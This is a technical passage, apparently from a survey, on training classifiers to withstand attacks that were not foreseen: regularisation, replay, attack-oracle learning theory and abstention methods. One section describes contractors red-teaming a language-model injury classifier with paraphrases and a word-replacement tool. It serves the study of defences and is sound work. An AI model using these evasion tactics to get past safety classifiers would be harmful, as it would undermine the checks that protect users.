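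The bound from 2025 does not require one set to contain the other. For attacks with sets S₁ and S₂ and a sample of n inputs, the difference between the two worst-case losses is at most

M₁ · (average of d₁(x) + d₂(x)) + D

dᵢ(x) is the farthest a change in Sᵢ can move the scores from h(x), and M₁ is the same kind of rate as ρ. D allows for sampling error. If the loss can't exceed 1 and the developer measures 10,000 images, D is about 0.014 at 95% confidence. The same expression also limits how much the loss under the union of the two attacks can exceed the clean loss.

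The penalty directly reduces only the distance for the known attack. Suppose ℓ2 changes move the scores by 0.5 on average and warps move them by 8. With M₁ = √2, the bound is about 12.0. Reducing the 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the bound to 11.5. That is still useless, since guessing among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. If warps moved the scores by 0.7 instead of 8, the bound would be 1.7 even without reducing the 0.5.

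A small gap can also come from a poor classifier. One that gives every class the same score has no gap, because its loss is equally high on clean and altered inputs. The theorem requires a bounded, continuous loss. Cross-entropy is unbounded, while the error rate, which Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues offer as a bounded alternative, jumps when the predicted label changes. Capped cross-entropy meets both conditions. The sample must also be separate from the training data, since a network may have learned to keep its scores steady only around its training images.

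### Results against unforeseen attacks

In the 2022 experiments, variation regularisation greatly improved robustness to warping. When the attacker could choose between ℓ2 changes and warping, it raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on ℓ2 changes to CIFAR-10 images from 0.8% to 34.4%. Clean accuracy fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. A larger network trained on ℓ∞ changes lost more clean accuracy, falling from 85.9% to 72.7%, while its union accuracy over all the attacks tested rose from 1.1% to 14.7%. On CIFAR-100, union accuracy stayed below 4% with regularisation.

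The 2025 experiment used a WideResNet-28-10 trained on ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Adversarial ℓ2 regularisation had λ = 1:

| Training | Clean | ℓ2 | Warping | ℓ∞ | Recolouring | Union of four | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 91.2% | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% | 8.7 |
| With penalty | 89.4% | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 31.3% | 17.2 |

The penalty hardly changed robustness to the known ℓ2 attack and lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points. Training time doubled to 17.2 hours in this table, but an appendix lists 11.2 hours for the penalised network.

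The ℓp accuracies come from AutoAttack, but the warping accuracy comes from a 20-step gradient search, so gradient masking may account for part of the 46-point gain.

The improvement is much smaller over a longer list of attacks. The researchers also tested ℓ2, ℓ∞, warping, recolouring and the eight main attacks of ImageNet-UA together, using weaker penalties. One alternative penalises the change in scores under random noise, which requires no search:

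| Known attack | Penalty | Clean | Known attack | Average of twelve | Union of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | none | 91.1% | 70.0% | 44.3% | 0.1% |
| ℓ2 | variation | 90.0% | 70.4% | 48.9% | 5.4% |
| ℓ2 | adversarial ℓ2 | 89.6% | 70.3% | 48.9% | 5.9% |
| ℓ2 | uniform noise | 88.3% | 66.7% | 49.2% | 6.2% |
| ℓ∞ | none | 85.5% | 51.0% | 48.7% | 1.3% |
| ℓ∞ | variation | 82.6% | 51.5% | 50.5% | 5.1% |
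| ℓ∞ | adversarial ℓ2 | 83.2% | 51.5% | 50.0% | 5.5% |
| ℓ∞ | uniform noise | 78.0% | 40.6% | 51.6% | 8.4% |

Union accuracy stays below 9%, so an attacker who can choose among the twelve attacks still defeats the classifier on more than nine images in ten. For the ℓ2-trained network, warping and recolouring account for about 60% of the average gain from adversarial ℓ2 regularisation. Accuracy under Gabor noise and kaleidoscope attacks falls slightly.

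Accuracy under warping depends heavily on the strength of the penalty, λ. The ℓ2-trained network was 17.4% accurate at λ = 0.5 and 48.2% accurate at λ = 1. A developer who tuned λ by testing it on warping would no longer be defending against an unforeseen attack.

The variation penalty can also be added to perceptual adversarial training. With a perceptual budget of 0.5, it raised union accuracy over ℓ∞, ℓ2, warping and recolouring from 2.1% to 24.9%. But with a budget of 1, accuracy was 27.8% without the penalty and 28.8% with it, so allowing a wider set of manipulations in training could also provide most of the gain seen at 0.5. On the 100-class version of ImageNet-UA, Kaufmann and colleagues measured an increase from 26.2% to 29.5%.

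### Augmentation and internal activations

Data augmentation alters the training images at random without searching for the worst alteration. Kaufmann and colleagues combined PixMix with TRADES training on ℓ∞ changes. The last column is average accuracy under the eight attacks of CIFAR-10-UA, the CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
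| PixMix only | 95.1% | 15.0% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 89.3% | 37.3% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255, with PixMix | 91.4% | 45.1% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 84.3% | 41.4% |

Adding PixMix at a budget of 4/255 improved unforeseen robustness more than doubling the budget did. It also raised clean accuracy, which the larger budget lowered. Part of the gain may arise because the training images resemble the test images, since PixMix and several of the benchmark's attacks all lay patterns over the picture. Augmentation alone is weak on ImageNet, where the best of three methods raised a ResNet-50's score from 1% to 6%.

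Developers can also apply the min-max method inside the network. *Latent* adversarial training splits the network into an early part f, which turns the input into internal activations, and a later part g, which turns those into an output. The attacker then changes the activations:

minimise E[ max { L(g(f(x) + δ), y) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε } ]

*Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) found that adversarially trained networks resist changes to their inputs but remain highly vulnerable to changes in their internal layers. It proposed training on such internal changes to improve ordinary ℓp robustness. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, applied the idea to unforeseen attacks. They argue that internal layers represent an input in a more compressed and abstract form, so a failure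 that is hard to find by changing pixels may be easier to find there. They don't expect a real attacker to have access to the activations.

Some changes to the activations could not come from any input, so Casper and colleagues keep each altered activation within the range seen in the current batch. A network might also reduce the effect of a fixed ε by making its activations larger, which would lower the loss without making the network more robust. The researchers tried adjusting the distance to each neuron's usual range, but this made no clear difference.

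They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for one epoch and tested it on 18 of Kaufmann and colleagues' attacks. For each method, they plotted accuracy under attack against clean accuracy at many checkpoints, then measured the area under the curve of best trade-offs. Latent training increased this area 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. Most checkpoints from ordinary ℓp training were less robust to the 18 attacks than the network had been before fine-tuning. Kaufmann and colleagues had found that ℓp training helps, but they trained networks fully rather than fine-tuning them briefly.

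The advantage was only about 1% for a language model that detects descriptions of injuries, tested on adversarial texts written by people. Casper and colleagues chose which layer to perturb by comparing clean and robust performance across layers, so the method needs a robustness test to guide that choice. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later version for language models that aims the perturbations at particular harmful behaviours. The developer has to specify the behaviour to prevent, but not the attack that would produce it.

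### Continual adaptive robustness

None of these methods makes a classifier reliably robust to attacks it has not trained on, so the developer may have to update it when a new attack appears. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues use a goal called continual adaptive robustness, which members of the same group had proposed in 2024. The defender keeps a list of known attacks, and measures the classifier by its worst-case loss over the whole list. The defender also sets two limits on this loss and a grace period Δt:

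- If the defender learned of an attack less than Δt ago, the loss must stay below the higher limit.
- At all other times, it must stay below the lower limit.

For example, a company might set loss limits of 1.5 and 0.8 and a grace period of two days. If its security team discovers a warping attack on Monday morning, the loss on the extended list may be as high as 1.5 at first, but must be below 0.8 by Wednesday morning. Penalising sensitivity helps the classifier stay within the higher limit by making it somewhat robust before the update, and fast retraining helps it meet the lower limit within the grace period.

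Time is measured from when the defender discovers the attack. An attacker who has secretly used a manipulation for a year has not violated either limit, because it is not on the list. The definition also limits the loss at each moment but does not count the mistakes a classifier makes over its lifetime.

### Forgetting and replay

Continual robust training is the researchers' procedure for meeting this goal. The developer first trains for 100 epochs against the attack they know, then fine-tunes for 10 epochs whenever another attack joins the list:

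```
train on the first known attack, with the penalty
deploy the classifier
whenever the defender learns of a new attack:
    add it to the list
    for each batch in 10 epochs:
        choose an attack from the list
        find the worst input and the largest change in scores
        lower the loss plus λ times that change
    deploy the updated classifier
```

The simplest choice in the loop is always to use the newest attack, but the classifier then loses robustness to earlier attacks. When the researchers fine-tuned their ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 network on warping alone, its accuracy under ℓ2 changes fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. Networks trained from scratch on both attacks reached 58% to 62% under ℓ2 changes, so a conflict between the attacks explains only part of the fall, and forgetting explains the rest.

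With adversarial ℓ2 regularisation in both stages, ℓ2 accuracy fell only to 62.2%. The penalty discourages large movements of the scores, so training on warping has less effect on the classifier's behaviour under ℓ2 changes. The penalty did not prevent forgetting over a longer sequence. After further updates on ℓ∞ changes and then recolouring, accuracy under warping was 25.8% with the penalty and 3.9% without it.

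Replay is more effective. The developer still has the formulas for the old attacks, so they can keep generating examples of them. Sampled replay picks each batch's attack with a version of Croce and Hein's error-weighted sampling, and maximum replay uses the maximum objective over all known attacks. Replay works best with an adversarial penalty, because penalising sensitivity to random noise during fine-tuning lowered union accuracy for many pairs of attacks.

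### Updating compared with retraining

These are the CIFAR-10 results after the network had met ℓ2 changes, warping, ℓ∞ changes and recolouring, in that order:

| Method | Clean | Average | Union | Hours for last update | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 90.4% | 42.3% | 2.5% | 3.1 | 16.1 |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 90.5% | 46.0% | 19.2% | 4.2 | 27.9 |
| Sampled replay | 86.6% | 54.4% | 29.4% | 2.3 | 15.7 |
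| Sampled replay, with penalty | 87.6% | 58.9% | 34.9% | 3.4 | 26.9 |
| Maximum replay | 83.6% | 57.7% | 36.0% | 8.5 | 26.8 |
| From scratch, maximum | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61.1 | 61.1 |
| From scratch, random attack per batch | 86.3% | 54.3% | 30.8% | 13.2 | 13.2 |

Sampled replay with the penalty came within 2.5 points of the best union accuracy from scratch in less than half the time, and had higher average and clean accuracy. The table understates the time retraining would take, because it includes only one run from scratch. Retraining after each of the three new attacks would take about 34 hours even with randomly chosen attacks, while the three penalised updates took 9.7 hours in total.

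But maximum replay without any penalty reached a slightly higher union accuracy in the same total time. The penalised method had higher clean accuracy and shorter updates. Before the first update, it also had 31.3% union accuracy over all four attacks, compared with 1.2% without the penalty. The penalty is therefore most useful while the defender doesn't yet know about the later attacks, or when the grace period is only a few hours.

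The order of the attacks matters too. When the researchers began with ℓ∞ changes and added ℓ2 changes last, maximum replay reached 41.5%, which is better than any run from scratch. Sampled replay reached 37.2% without the penalty and 38.2% with it.

The CIFAR-10 result doesn't hold on the other datasets. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch with the maximum objective reached 55.3% union accuracy in 14.6 hours. Sampled replay with the penalty took about 3.6 hours in total but reached 42.6%, compared with 36.3% without the penalty. On CIFAR-100, the penalty generally did not improve on plain fine-tuning, and training from scratch was better than either. The researchers suggest that robustness to several attacks is hard to achieve there, since clean accuracy is only 60% to 70%.

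### Choosing attacks from a long list

Searching every set for every batch becomes too slow as the list grows. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Adversarial Sampling*, treat the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide how often to try each of several slot machines with unknown payouts. Their method fine-tunes a robust network on one attack per batch and picks attack v with a probability proportional to

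wᵥ · [ exp(αRᵥ) + √(2 ln N / Nᵥ) ]

The developer sets the importance wᵥ and the constant α. N is the total number of choices so far, and Nᵥ is the number of times the developer has chosen attack v. The square root favours attacks that the developer has rarely chosen. After 200 choices, it is about 2.3 for an attack chosen twice and 0.7 for one chosen 20 times.

The first part of the reward Rᵥ measures how quickly the loss under attack v has been falling, and the second estimates how training on v affects the loss under the remaining attacks. Suppose that between two batches of fog, the developer trains on three batches of snow and one of ℓ∞ changes, and the loss under fog falls from 1.2 to 1.0. The logarithm of the loss falls by 0.18, and the method credits three quarters of that to snow and one quarter to ℓ∞. This estimate is rough, because the ℓ∞ batch may have raised the loss under fog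 while the snow batches lowered it.

Wang and colleagues had reason to include these side effects. When they fine-tuned a network on one attack at a time, the losses in robustness across 11 attacks outweighed the gains. Training on ℓp changes improved robustness to most of the other attack types, but training on most of those types reduced robustness to ℓp changes.

They tested the method on 21 attacks, using small networks previously trained only on ℓp changes. On CIFAR-10, ten epochs of fine-tuning raised the weighted average accuracy from 33.5% to 51.8%. Croce and Hein's sampling reached 51.5%, and choosing attacks at random with fixed probabilities reached 51.4%. The 0.3-point lead is smaller than the standard deviation between runs (0.35). On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the lead was 1.4 points. The method took about 40 minutes, compared with 13 hours for training on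 all 21 attacks at every step.

Wang and colleagues call these attacks unforeseen because the network's initial training did not include them. But fine-tuning used the same 21 attacks as the test, so the results measure how well a developer can repair known weaknesses. Wang and colleagues also report only averages, not union accuracy.

For an update of this kind, the developer needs a description of the attack precise enough to search its manipulation set for the worst input on every batch. A published paper or an in-house security team can supply that description. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues note that a developer who instead discovers the attack from inputs that have already fooled the classifier would need a monitoring system that can detect the attack and reproduce it.

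## What can be guaranteed when the attacker is known only through its attacks

A developer can train against an attack without a description of its manipulation set. For example, a security team might hand over a program that edits malware until a detector misses it, and the developer can run it on every training example without knowing which edits it can make. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, ask what a developer can guarantee with this kind of access and no assumptions about S(x).

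An attack oracle is a program that takes a classifier and a labelled example (x, y) and looks for a member of S(x) that the classifier gets wrong. A perfect oracle returns one if it exists and otherwise correctly reports that there is none. An imperfect oracle sometimes misses errors. Developers can also combine oracles. For example, running a perfect oracle for warps and then one for recolouring gives a perfect oracle for the union of the two sets.

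### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

The number of examples and attacks a developer needs depends on how rich the class of available classifiers is. In one simple class, the inputs are points on a line, and each classifier labels points up to its threshold positive and the rest negative.

The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Thresholds can label any single point either way. With two points, no threshold makes the left one negative and the right one positive, so thresholds have VC dimension 1. In ordinary training, a class with a low VC dimension needs few examples.

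The Littlestone dimension of a class of classifiers is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on even the best learner in the following game. The opponent presents inputs one at a time, the learner predicts each label, and the opponent then announces the true label. The opponent may choose the labels as the game goes on, as long as at least one classifier in the class fits all of them. If the Littlestone dimension is finite, the class is online learnable.

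On 1,023 ordered points, the opponent can force ten mistakes on a learner that uses thresholds. The opponent starts with point 512 and announces the opposite of whatever label the learner predicts. A negative label leaves points 1 to 511 undecided, and a positive label leaves points 513 to 1,023. Either way 511 points remain, and the opponent repeats the step on the middle remaining point, leaving 255, 127, 63, 31, 15, 7, 3, 1 and then none, with one mistake each time. The learner can limit its mistakes to ten by predicting whatever most of the remaining thresholds predict, because each mistake then rules out at least half of them, and there are only 1,024 to begin with. On the real line there is always another point between any two, so the opponent can force mistakes forever, although the VC dimension is still 1.

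The same game can describe an attack. Suppose unaltered inputs occur only at position 0, where the label is positive, and at position 1,024, where it is negative. The attacker can move the positive input to any position up to some t, and the negative input to any position beyond t. A developer who knew S(x) would put the threshold at t and never make an error. Otherwise, the developer has to find t from the attacks, and collecting more unaltered inputs would not help.

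Montasser and colleagues prove that, for a class containing k thresholds, some attacker succeeds at least ½ log₂(k − 1) times, which is about five here. This is weaker than the game's bound of ten because they draw the manipulation set at random in advance, whereas the opponent in the game can adapt the labels to the learner. On the real line, the bound for attacks is also infinite.

### CycleRobust

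Montasser and colleagues give a simple training algorithm, CycleRobust, for a developer with a perfect attack oracle. It uses an online learner, which takes a list of labelled inputs and returns a classifier. The learner makes at most d mistakes, where d is the Littlestone dimension, and changes its classifier only after a mistake.

```
Z ← an empty list
h ← the online learner's classifier for Z
repeat:
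    for each training example (x, y):
        run the attack oracle on h and (x, y)
        if it returns a misclassified input z:
            add (z, y) to Z
            h ← the online learner's classifier for Z
until a full pass finds no errors
return h
```

The algorithm assumes the realisable case, in which some classifier in the class withstands every allowed manipulation. Every input the oracle returns then counts as a mistake in the online game, so the oracle can return at most d inputs. Each pass except the last finds at least one mistake, so there are at most d + 1 passes.

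To make the robust error at most ε with probability 1 − δ, CycleRobust needs a number of training examples proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε. It makes about d times as many oracle calls. For the 1,023-point example, the constants in the proof give about 3,400 training examples for a robust error of at most 1% with 95% confidence. Eleven passes over them take about 37,000 oracle calls.

The proof works because the final classifier depends on very few examples. At most ten of the 3,400 caused an update, and running the algorithm on those alone would give the same classifier. The others serve as a test set, and the classifier withstood the oracle on all of them. That would be unlikely for a classifier built from so few examples if it failed on more than 1% of new ones.

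A more complicated algorithm in the same paper needs a number of training examples that depends on the VC dimension and a related quantity, but not on d. However, it needs far more oracle calls, and their number grows exponentially with the VC dimension and is still proportional to d. If no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, a different simple algorithm achieves a robust error of at most twice the lowest possible value, plus ε.

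### The price of not knowing the set

With a perfect attack oracle and no other information about S(x), a developer can learn a class robustly exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. A finite dimension is sufficient because CycleRobust can then learn the class. It is also necessary, because every class with an infinite Littlestone dimension contains arbitrarily many thresholds, so the lower bound for thresholds applies. A developer who knows S(x) needs only a finite VC dimension, as the same three researchers showed in 2019. Thresholds on the real line and linear classifiers are therefore robustly learnable when S(x) is known, but not when the developer has only the attack oracle.

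Computers store numbers with limited precision, so every Littlestone dimension is finite in practice. For a threshold on a 32-bit input, it is only 32. A network with 267 million 32-bit parameters can represent at most 2 to the power of 8.5 billion classifiers, so its Littlestone dimension is at most 8.5 billion. A limit of 8.5 billion successful attacks is too high to help a defender, and nobody could run a learner that takes a majority vote over all the classifiers the network can represent.

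It is also unclear how many calls to the attack oracle a learner needs for most classes. The general lower bound grows only like log log d. For a class with d = 65,536, it shows that at least about two calls are needed, while the online learner may make 65,536 mistakes. Montasser and colleagues leave open which figure is closer to the number needed.

Under the theorem, the training procedure doesn't need a definition of the set S(x), but whoever builds the oracle does, because a perfect oracle has S(x) programmed into it. A perfect search is also intractable, even for simple sets.

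### Imperfect attackers and PGD training

The guarantee for an imperfect oracle covers only the attacker used in training. In Montasser and colleagues' method, the developer attacks fresh examples one at a time, updates the classifier after each error, and stops once a classifier has classified enough consecutive attacked examples correctly.

For the threshold classifiers, the learner can stop once a classifier gets 540 attacked examples in a row right. A classifier that the attacker fools more than 1% of the time would do this with a probability below 0.45%. The learner tries at most 11 classifiers, so the chance of accepting one that is fooled this often is under 5%. In the worst case, the developer needs 5,940 examples.

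This guarantee requires that the attacker does not learn or change, and that some classifier in the class withstands it completely. The guarantee is also less useful when the attacker is weak. If the attacker returned every input unchanged, for example, any accurate classifier would meet the guarantee.

PGD training resembles this model, since PGD can miss errors and the training loop uses only the inputs the search returns. But in 2021 Montasser and colleagues knew of no proof that adversarial training produces a classifier that withstands future manipulations from S(x), or even those PGD would find. Their theorem doesn't supply one, because gradient descent on a deep network has no proven limit on its mistakes, and the realisable case does not apply when the best CIFAR-10 networks fail on about a quarter of attacked images. Robust overfitting is another reason not to assume such a guarantee.

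A developer can still test the finished network. If they run a fixed version of PGD on 1,000 images that they did not use for training or for choosing a checkpoint, the measured accuracy is within about three percentage points of the true accuracy against that version of PGD, with 95% confidence. But there is no proof that training will produce a network with high measured accuracy, or that this accuracy will hold against other attackers.

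### Counting successful attacks after release

Montasser and colleagues also consider a defender who keeps learning after release. The attacker knows the current classifier and receives a stream of new examples to alter. The defender predicts a label for each altered example, learns the true label, and may then update the classifier. In the realisable case, the number of successful attacks is at most the online learner's mistake bound, which is d for the best learner.

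This bound holds for any attacker, including one who adapts to the classifier or switches to a new type of manipulation. In the threshold example, an attacker could use small shifts for a year and then start using large ones, but would still succeed at most ten times in total. Continual adaptive robustness, from the previous section, does not limit the number of successful attacks.

For the bound to apply, the defender must learn of every successful attack and update the classifier before the next one. An attacker who fools a malware detector can send the same file to thousands of computers before anyone labels it correctly. This counts as one success only if the detector is updated on every computer immediately after the first mistake. Montasser and colleagues suggest the model for classifiers that run in the cloud or on devices that receive frequent updates.

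### When the defender knows a family of sets

Real defenders usually know something about S(x). *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) assumes that the developer can name a family of manipulation sets that includes the true one. For example, the family might contain the ℓ2 balls of every radius.

Of any two balls in that family, one contains the other. So if some classifier in a class with finite VC dimension withstands the true set, a developer can learn the class from ordinary training examples, without an attack oracle. The developer finds the largest radius at which some classifier in the class still labels all the training examples robustly, then uses that classifier. The true radius cannot be larger, because some classifier in the class also labels all the training examples robustly at the true radius.

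Suppose the attacker on the line can move positive and negative inputs by the same unknown distance. The largest distance that leaves the labels consistent is 511, so the developer can put the threshold in the middle before the first attack and make no errors. If the two distances can differ, the developer must again find t from attacks. Assuming equal distances therefore avoids up to ten errors.

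The general result needs a number of training examples proportional to D·2^D/ε, where D is the VC dimension. At D = 30, 2^D exceeds a billion. The method also has to solve the min-max problem exactly at each radius it tries, which nobody can do for a deep network.

If no classifier is perfectly robust, the developer needs a perfect attack oracle as well as training examples, even for some ordered families and classes with a VC dimension of 1. The developer also needs an oracle when the family combines several ordered families, such as ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls of unknown radius. In that case, the developer trains one classifier for each norm and uses the oracle to learn which to trust. Unlike the training methods for several norms described earlier, this method does not require a budget for each norm.

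In strategic classification, a related problem, people alter their own data to get a favourable decision. A manipulation graph connects each input to the inputs a person could turn it into. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) gives a tight bound of d log k on a version of the Littlestone dimension for this problem, where k is the largest number of alternatives any input has. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (2024) defines a measure equal to the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes when the graph is known and some classifier is perfect. Both papers extend their results to an unknown graph from a known family.

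### People as the attackers

For some tasks, nobody can program an attack oracle because only a person can tell whether an altered input keeps its label. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) hired people to search for attacks. The researchers trained a language model to read three sentences of a story and a proposed next sentence, and to detect whether a character was injured in the new sentence. An error was an injury that the classifier classified as safe. The attackers could write anything, so their attacks were not confined to a ball or a list of edits.

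The researchers started with 166,210 labelled passages and added adversarial examples in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote passages by hand until the classifier gave an injury a low score, which produced 1,492 training examples.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier, another 12,514 examples.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, which added 4,904.

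After each round they trained a new classifier, removing as many ordinary passages as they had added adversarial ones. They then measured how long contractors took to find an error, on average, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Method of attack | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

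Adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed to find an error. A contractor with the tool would find about 18 errors in eight hours of searching, down from 37. The remaining errors also seemed less blatant, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one researcher's ratings of ten passages per classifier.

Accuracy on ordinary passages did not improve. Among 2,447 injuries in a new random sample, the original and final classifiers each missed two. Both rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, because Ziegler and colleagues had set a very cautious threshold. With so few misses, random sampling could hardly have detected an improvement, so they also measured the time per error.

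As in the theory of imperfect oracles, the result applies only to the attackers who took part, and other attackers might not need twice as long. The contractors tended to submit borderline cases, particularly against the more robust classifiers. When members of the research team attacked the classifiers with the same tool but different tactics, they found failures that were more blatant and described injuries directly.

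### Declining to classify

A defender can avoid some errors by letting the classifier decline an input, perhaps passing it to a person. Lechner and colleagues show that declining can help even when a perfect attack oracle doesn't. Their example is the threshold problem on the real line, where the attacker can move positive and negative inputs by different unknown distances and no finite number of oracle calls is enough.

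The developer trains one classifier assuming that only positive inputs move, and this classifier labels everything up to almost 1,024 as positive. A second classifier, trained assuming that only negative inputs move, labels everything beyond 0 as negative. The combined classifier answers only where the two agree. It labels both unaltered inputs correctly and never mislabels an altered one, but it declines to label any altered input. Lechner and colleagues count this as a success because their loss penalises declining to answer only if the input is unaltered.

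They extend the idea by answering only where all the classifiers that fit the training data agree. This works for every manipulation set, with no oracle, if the region of disagreement shrinks in proportion as the training data narrow the choice of classifier. It does for thresholds, but not always for intervals, which label points between two ends positive and all others negative. If every training example is negative, a short positive interval could still lie in any gap between examples, so the classifiers disagree in every gap.

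*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) solves the interval problem by letting the developer see the unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to decline. Suppose the positive training examples are at 4, 5 and 6, and the nearest negative ones are at 1 and 9. The developer can avoid all errors by labelling inputs from 4 to 6 positive, labelling those up to 1 or from 9 upwards negative, and declining the rest.

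Now suppose that all the training examples are negative, at 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100. A test batch of 100 inputs has 60 between 10 and 20, and no more than five in any other gap. The developer declines the 60 and labels the rest negative. The true interval lies inside a single gap, so the developer makes at most five errors. Without seeing the batch, the developer would not know which gap the attacker had filled, and would have to decline inputs in all the gaps or risk 60 errors.

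Their algorithm, Rejectron, applies this reasoning to any class with a finite VC dimension. In the realisable case, it works as follows:

```
h ← a classifier that fits the training labels
repeat:
    c ← the classifier that fits the training labels and differs
        from h on the most test inputs not yet declined
    if c and h differ on at most a share ε of the batch: stop
    decline every input on which c and h differ
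label the remaining inputs with h
```

When the loop stops, h is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the batch. The true labelling is one of the candidates for c, so if h made more errors than that, the loop would continue. Each round declines more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Because h and every c agree on all the training examples, the algorithm never declines any of them, and it therefore declines few new inputs from the same source.

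With n training examples, n test inputs and VC dimension D, both the error rate on the test batch and the share of unaltered inputs declined are at most

√((2D/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

with probability 1 − δ. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2, so 100,000 training examples give a limit of about 2.7% at 95% confidence. The attacker may replace any number of test inputs with anything at all, after seeing h and the algorithm. This is the broadest guarantee against unknown manipulations in this section, but it needs a lot of data. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, a limit of 10% would take almost seven billion training examples and as many test inputs.

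The guarantee also allows the classifier to decline every attacked input. If the attacker changes 80% of a batch, the classifier may decline all of those inputs and a further 2.7% of the batch. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that no general limit on declined inputs is possible, because in cases like the crowded gap the classifier ought to decline. An attacker can therefore stop the classifier from labeling altered inputs, which may be as harmful as an error if nobody is available to review them. The developer also has to wait for a batch, although a moderation service could label images immediately and recheck them at the end of each day.

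Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on handwritten letters. Their attacker found one misclassified image of each of eight letters and submitted each image 3,000 times, with tiny changes to a single pixel. SelectiveNet, a network that decides separately for each input whether to decline, mislabelled these copies. The simplified method trains a second classifier to distinguish the test batch from the training data, and declines inputs that this classifier clearly assigns to the test batch. At a suitable setting, the method had a low error rate and declined few unaltered letters. But thousands of near-identical copies are easy to detect, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the method would perform against an attacker who varies the inputs.

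Seeing the test batch can also help a classifier that must always answer. In *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) choose a classifier that is correct and robust on the training examples and gives a constant label in the neighbourhood of each altered test input. For a VC dimension of 2 and 100,000 examples, its error is below 0.05% with 95% confidence. But the guarantee requires that the developer know the manipulation set and that some classifier withstand a larger set, which is a ball of twice the radius if the original set is a ball.

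### Declining when confidence is low

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, propose a method that works on ordinary deep networks and needs no test batch. Standard adversarial training teaches the network to be confident in the true label everywhere in the ball, but has no effect on its confidence outside it. Their method instead trains the network to become less confident as the input moves away from the original, in the hope that its confidence will stay low beyond the ball.

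For each change δ that the search finds, the training target is a mixture of the true label and equal probabilities for all classes. The weight on the true label is

λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ

With ρ = 10 and ten classes, a change that uses a tenth of the budget gives λ ≈ 0.35, so the target probability for the true class is about 41%. At half the budget it is just over 10%, almost the same as for every other class. The search looks for the input on which the network is most confident in a wrong label, since the classifier would reject a low-confidence wrong answer. Half of each batch consists of unaltered images with their usual labels.

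After training, the developer sets a confidence threshold so that the classifier declines to label at most 1% of the unaltered images it would have labelled correctly. The classifier then declines any input on which its confidence is below the threshold.

The mixed targets also avoid the conflict between overlapping balls described earlier. Suppose there are only two inputs, a distance ε apart, with different labels, and they occur 30% and 70% of the time. Each lies in the other's ball, so standard adversarial training can't get the error below 30%. With the mixed targets, the network can label both inputs correctly, because the target for an attacked input at distance ε gives both labels equal weight.

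Stutz and colleagues trained only on ℓ∞ changes but report better robustness to larger ℓ∞ changes, to ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes, to changes of a few pixels, and to altered borders around the image. For each ℓp type, they ran seven attacks designed to make the network confident in a wrong label, with up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps. The test counts errors only on inputs that the classifier accepts, so the results are not comparable with the robust accuracies on RobustBench, where the classifier must label every input correctly.

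Unlike Rejectron, this method has no guarantee for new attacks. It relies on the network's low confidence extending to inputs it never saw in training, and an attacker needs to find only one input where it doesn't. Earlier methods of detecting adversarial examples failed in this respect. Goldwasser and colleagues note that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated all ten that they studied in 2017. Because the network processes each input separately, an attacker who finds one confident error can also submit it repeatedly, as in the experiment with handwritten letters.
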